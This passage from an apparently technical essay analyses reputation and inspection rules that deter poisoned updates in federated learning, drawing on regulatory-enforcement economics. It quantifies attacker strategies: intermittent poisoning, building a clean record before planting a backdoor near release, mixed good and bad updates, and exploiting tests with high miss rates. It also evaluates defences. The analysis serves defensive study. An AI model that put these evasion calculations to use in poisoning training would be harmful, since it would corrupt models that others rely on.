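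The value of a reputation also shrinks as training nears its end. Suppose a good reputation is worth 0.1 to the sender in each remaining round. With 90 rounds left, *L* is 9 and the manager needs to examine 10% of updates. With 10 rounds left it needs to examine half, and in the last round it needs to examine all of them.

### When the only penalty is closer scrutiny

Some rules punish a bad update only by examining the sender more often afterwards. Harrington analysed this kind of enforcement in 1988 to explain why many firms obey environmental rules despite rare inspections and small fines. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) restates his model and tests it in the laboratory.

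The agency divides firms into two groups. It inspects the first group rarely and fines violators lightly, and it inspects the second often and fines violators heavily. A firm caught violating in the first group moves to the second, and can return only after an inspection finds it complying. In one version of the experiment, the groups worked as follows:

| | Lightly inspected group | Heavily inspected group |
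|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine per period | 10 | 150 |
| Move after an inspection | To the heavily inspected group if violating | Back with 90% probability if complying |

Complying cost 200 per period, more than the expected fine in either group. It was still worthwhile in the heavily inspected group because it gave the firm a chance to return to the other group. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derives the highest cost at which a firm in the heavily inspected group will comply. With these numbers and a 90% chance that the game continues each period, that cost is about 353. If the chance of returning after a successful inspection is 10% instead of 90%, it falls to about 173, so a firm with a cost of 200 never complies.

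Harrington called this effect leverage, since the agency gets more compliance than its fines alone would produce. But the model predicts that the firm violates whenever its good standing puts it in the lightly inspected group, and complies whenever it is in the heavily inspected one. In the laboratory, student participants complied 11% of the time when lightly inspected and 63% when heavily inspected, against predictions of 0% and 100%.

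A manager that accepts updates by default could face the same pattern. Suppose it examines 10% of a trusted sender's updates, and after one failure examines everything until the sender has sent ten good updates in a row. On average, a sender that poisons its updates whenever it is trusted gets nine bad ones accepted and is caught on the tenth. It then sends ten good updates to regain trust. About 45% of its updates are therefore poisoned and accepted, and the cycle can continue for as long as training does. Permanent exclusion after the first failure would have limited it to an average of nine accepted bad updates.

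Friesen explains why this penalty cannot produce full compliance. A firm that always complies pays the same compliance cost in both groups, so moving to the heavily inspected group does not hurt it. To make firms comply in the lightly inspected group, the agency must raise the expected fine there above the cost of complying, as it would without the groups. Likewise, an honest sender loses nothing by having every update examined if the test never errs. The manager therefore needs to take away something the sender values, such as payment, influence or the right to take part.

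Friesen also found a scheme that needs fewer inspections than Harrington's, in which the agency moves firms into the heavily inspected group at random and never inspects the others. This saves money if the agency will settle for partial compliance, but a manager using the scheme would accept every poisoned update from senders in the uninspected group.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat air polluters more harshly, with high fines and a high-priority designation. However, *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the agency does not know their costs. A model manager is in a similar position because it does not know how much each sender would gain from a successful attack.

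### A server that plays the game

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Robust Federated Learning* treats the choice of updates as a game in which each client can send a good or a bad update and the server can accept or ignore it. The server estimates each client's probability of sending good updates from the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing only its own strategy.

In the experiments, the algorithm settled within 30 rounds and identified all the bad clients in every scenario. Its accuracy was at least 15.8% better than the best earlier methods in the "flipping" scenario and at least 2.3% better in the "noisy" one. These results show that the algorithm can identify faulty and noisy clients, but they are weaker evidence about clients that predict the server's response and choose their updates accordingly.

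The server in this game has no separate option to examine an update. With the values used above, a manager that can only accept or ignore updates is indifferent between the two at the 4.8% threshold found earlier. Adding a perfect test lowers the threshold to 0.5%, so the option to examine greatly reduces how much poisoning an equilibrium allows.

Any such strategy also depends on estimates of the attacker's payoffs. If the manager examines 10% of updates because it believes *L* is 9, but *L* is really 4, each poisoned update earns the sender 0.5 on average. A rational sender then poisons every update, and 90% of them get in until the manager reacts. Real behaviour may change less abruptly. Cason and Gangadharan found that violation rates rose as complying became more expensive, but did not jump from 0 to 100% at the predicted thresholds.

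### Building up a record and spending it

Losing a reputation does not deter a sender that built it up for a single attack. If one successful attack is worth 50 to the sender and its reputation is worth 9, the manager has to examine 85% of its updates to make the attack unprofitable. If the sender has no use for its reputation after the attack, no examination rate below 100% will deter it.

A sender gains from this kind of patience when the rule checks trusted senders less often. Suppose the manager copies BOINC's adaptive replication, with a perfect test and the earlier 1/*N* formula. Here *N* is the number of checks in a row that the sender has passed, and the manager checks everything until *N* reaches 10. The next table shows what a sender gains by waiting longer before it turns bad.

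| Count when the sender turns bad | Good updates sent first, on average | Chance of a check | Bad updates accepted before it is caught | Share of all its updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 | 45% |
| 20 | 155 | 5% | 19 | 11% |
| 50 | 1,190 | 2% | 49 | 4% |
| 100 | 4,915 | 1% | 99 | 2% |

A patient attacker does far more honest work for each bad update, which would discourage someone who is paid to cheat. But a patient attacker also gets 99 bad updates in a row, and one who wants to plant a backdoor shortly before release may consider that worth almost 5,000 good ones.

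Under the 2021 rule, a good reputation only ensures that the manager examines an update. A sender at reputation 1 that starts sending only bad updates would stay above *T* for about 32 epochs, ignoring forwarding income and assuming a 10% miss rate, δ = 0.01 and *T* = 0.5. About three bad updates would pass the test in that time.

Weighting by reputation falls between the two. In Jia and colleagues' system, the weight in each round depends on verdicts from earlier rounds, so the first bad update from a trusted participant enters at full weight. The running totals of good and bad verdicts both shrink by 5% per round, so a participant with a long, perfect record has a total of 20 for good verdicts and near 0 for bad ones. One bad verdict lowers its reputation from 1 to 0.95. If it then sends only bad updates and the verdicts are always right, its reputation takes 14 rounds to fall below a newcomer's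 0.5, counting the first bad verdict. By then, its bad updates have had as much total weight as ten updates at full reputation. A vote on each new model could stop the attack sooner if the damage shows in the validation results.

### One bad update in three

A sender can also mix good and bad updates indefinitely. Under the 2021 rule, a good update earns its generator δ/2 and a bad one loses it δ. If a share *x* of its examined updates are bad, its reputation holds steady when

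(1 − *x*) · δ/2 = *x* · δ

which gives *x* = 1/3. This leaves out forwarding rewards and normalisation.

The first simulation suggests that forwarding makes the rule more lenient. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues gave each of the 100 participants a random probability of sending good updates, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the one-in-three limit alone had determined reputations, everyone who sent good updates less than two thirds of the time would have ended at reputation 0, and the correlation between reputation and good conduct would have been about 0.78. The measured correlation was 0.977, and reputations were spread over the whole range. Participants who sent good updates much less than two thirds of the time must therefore have kept some reputation, probably by forwarding other people's good updates.

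Normalisation, by contrast, can lower the share of bad updates a sender can get away with, because it compares everyone with the best participant. Without forwarding income, a sender would settle at a reputation of 1 − 3*x*, so it could send only one bad update in six and stay at *T* = 0.5. If it earned as much from forwarding as the best participant did, it would settle at 1 − 1.5*x*, and the limit would again be one in three. The manager would examine all of this sender's updates, so the bad ones would still do harm only if the test missed them.

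### Poisoned updates that earn reputation

When a test misses a bad update, the sender gets the reward for a good one. The test's errors therefore affect later decisions as well as the current one. The table shows the average change in a generator's reputation per examined update under the 2021 rule, again without forwarding or normalisation. The second row uses the error rates from the earlier examples, and the third uses FedMAST's error rates in the attack with the most false alarms.

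| Test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Change per good update | Change per bad update | Share of bad updates at which reputation holds steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | +0.50δ | −1.00δ | 33% |
| Earlier examples | 10% | 5% | +0.43δ | −0.85δ | 33% |
| FedMAST | 8% | 24% | +0.14δ | −0.88δ | 14% |
| PoCQ | 61% | 1% | +0.49δ | −0.09δ | 85% |
| VBFL | 71% | 8% | +0.38δ | +0.07δ | reputation always rises |
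| LBFL | 42% | 77% | −0.66δ | −0.37δ | reputation always falls |

If a test misses more than two thirds of bad updates, a sender can gain reputation by sending only bad updates. LBFL's errors would make honest senders lose reputation faster than attackers do. An attacker using LIE against PoCQ would gain at least as much reputation as an honest participant, and could eventually rank above honest participants whose updates were wrongly flagged.

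Reputation can help when a test misses attacks at random, because a sender that escapes detection once will probably fail a later test. It cannot make up for a test that consistently misses one kind of attack.

### Intermittent and stealthy attacks in experiments

Results from Younesi and colleagues (2025) suggest that stealth is more dangerous than irregular timing. On CIFAR-10, their system detected attackers who alternated between good and bad behaviour about as well as those who always flipped labels, but it did somewhat worse against statistical mimicry and much worse against ALIE. The drift in statistical mimicry is too small to notice in any one round, but it accumulates because it always points the same way.

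The alternating attackers kept to a fixed ratio of good to bad behaviour. A sender that tracked its own reputation and attacked only when that reputation was high would be a harder test of the rule. Pausing might not weaken its attack much, since the backdoor that Kaur and colleagues tested in 2026 lasted about as long after an intermittent attack as after a continuous one.

Jia and colleagues (2026) report 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious nodes, within half a percentage point of a central defence that has its own trusted data. They also prove that the expected reputations of honest and malicious nodes separate, assuming each group's success rate stays constant. They describe this result as a guide to intuition, not a full proof for adaptive behaviour.

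Their figures can be used to estimate what a mixed strategy would achieve. At least three evaluators judge each update on different parts of a public data set, and the majority decides. Jia and colleagues put the error rate of these verdicts at up to 17%, allowing for evaluators who make the same mistakes. If the rate is 17% for both good and bad updates, an honest participant's reputation settles at 0.83, and that of an attacker who poisons a fifth of its updates settles at 0.70. The attacker would then have about 84% of an honest participant's influence.

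### Countermeasures and their cost to honest senders

The manager can make reputation harder to gain than to lose. If one bad verdict cancels *k* good ones, a sender's reputation falls when more than 1/(1 + *k*) of its verdicts are bad, whether from poisoned updates or false alarms. The 2021 rule has *k* = 2. Raising *k* to 9 would limit a cheat to one bad verdict in ten, but honest participants whose updates fail the test more often than that would also lose reputation. At FedMAST's overall false-alarm rate of 13.5%, even an average honest sender would lose reputation once *k* exceeded about 6.4.

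Christoforou and colleagues explain that BOINC's older policy let computers gain reputation slowly and lose it quickly, while its newer, harsher one drops a cheat's reputation to the minimum at once. The newer policy suits a system that checks results by comparing copies. But with a test that gives 5% false alarms, an honest sender would get an average of five bad verdicts per 100 examinations, and under the Exponential type those five would cut its reputation to 1/32.

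Permanent penalties have the same problem. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1984 model by Greenberg that adds a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. This group greatly reduces violations when inspections are accurate, but if inspectors sometimes accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in it. *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement* (Harford, 1991) also allows for errors that affect both who pays fines and who moves between groups.

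When old evidence fades, honest senders can recover from false alarms and nobody can rely on good behaviour from long ago, but attackers can recover too. With Jia and colleagues' 5% fading, a participant that sends one bad update every 45 rounds would have its reputation back above 0.99 before each attack. Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, warn that rules which ignore earlier rounds altogether let an attacker spread its attack over time.

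A longer memory can help an attacker. If evidence faded by 1% per round instead of 5%, an attacker with a long, perfect record would lose only 0.01 of reputation for the first bad verdict, and could send 69 bad updates before falling below 0.5, instead of 14. The manager could let good evidence fade by 5% and bad evidence by 1%, but an honest participant with a 5% false-alarm rate would then settle at a reputation of 0.79 instead of 0.95.

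Honest senders may also change their behaviour for good reasons. Chu and colleagues wanted a classifier that recognises web pages on sensitive subjects such as health. An older classifier, trained on pages from before the pandemic, recognised only 53% of pages about COVID-19. The first participants to label such pages correctly would have sent unusual updates, and a rule that treats sudden changes as suspicious might have rejected them when they were most useful.

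A minimum examination rate for everyone harms honest senders much less. If the manager examines at least 5% of each sender's updates, even the most trusted cheat gets an average of only 19 bad updates accepted before a perfect test catches it, compared with 99 at a rate of 1%. If the test instead has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest sender examined at the minimum rate would face one false alarm every 400 rounds on average. That is tolerable if a false alarm slightly lowers the sender's reputation, but not if it leads to permanent exclusion.

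The manager must also keep secret whether it will examine an update until the sender has committed to that update. It can still publish the examination probability, which senders need to know if it is to deter them. This secrecy does not harm honest senders. Hiding the verdicts as well would make it harder for attackers to learn what passes the test, but honest senders could then no longer contest false alarms. In the 2021 protocol, they would also be unable to claim their rewards, because they need the published fingerprints of good updates to make a claim.

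The manager could also examine a sender's old updates after catching it misbehaving. Cason and Gangadharan summarise a 1993 experiment by Alm and colleagues in which cheating led to audits of later periods under some rules and earlier periods under others. People complied less when the audits covered later periods, because they could cheat until they were caught and then comply until the extra audits ended. A manager that stored past updates could hold a sender accountable for all of them, but the stored updates might reveal participants' private data. The manager would also need to know which updates came from the same participant, which the co-utility protocol deliberately hides.
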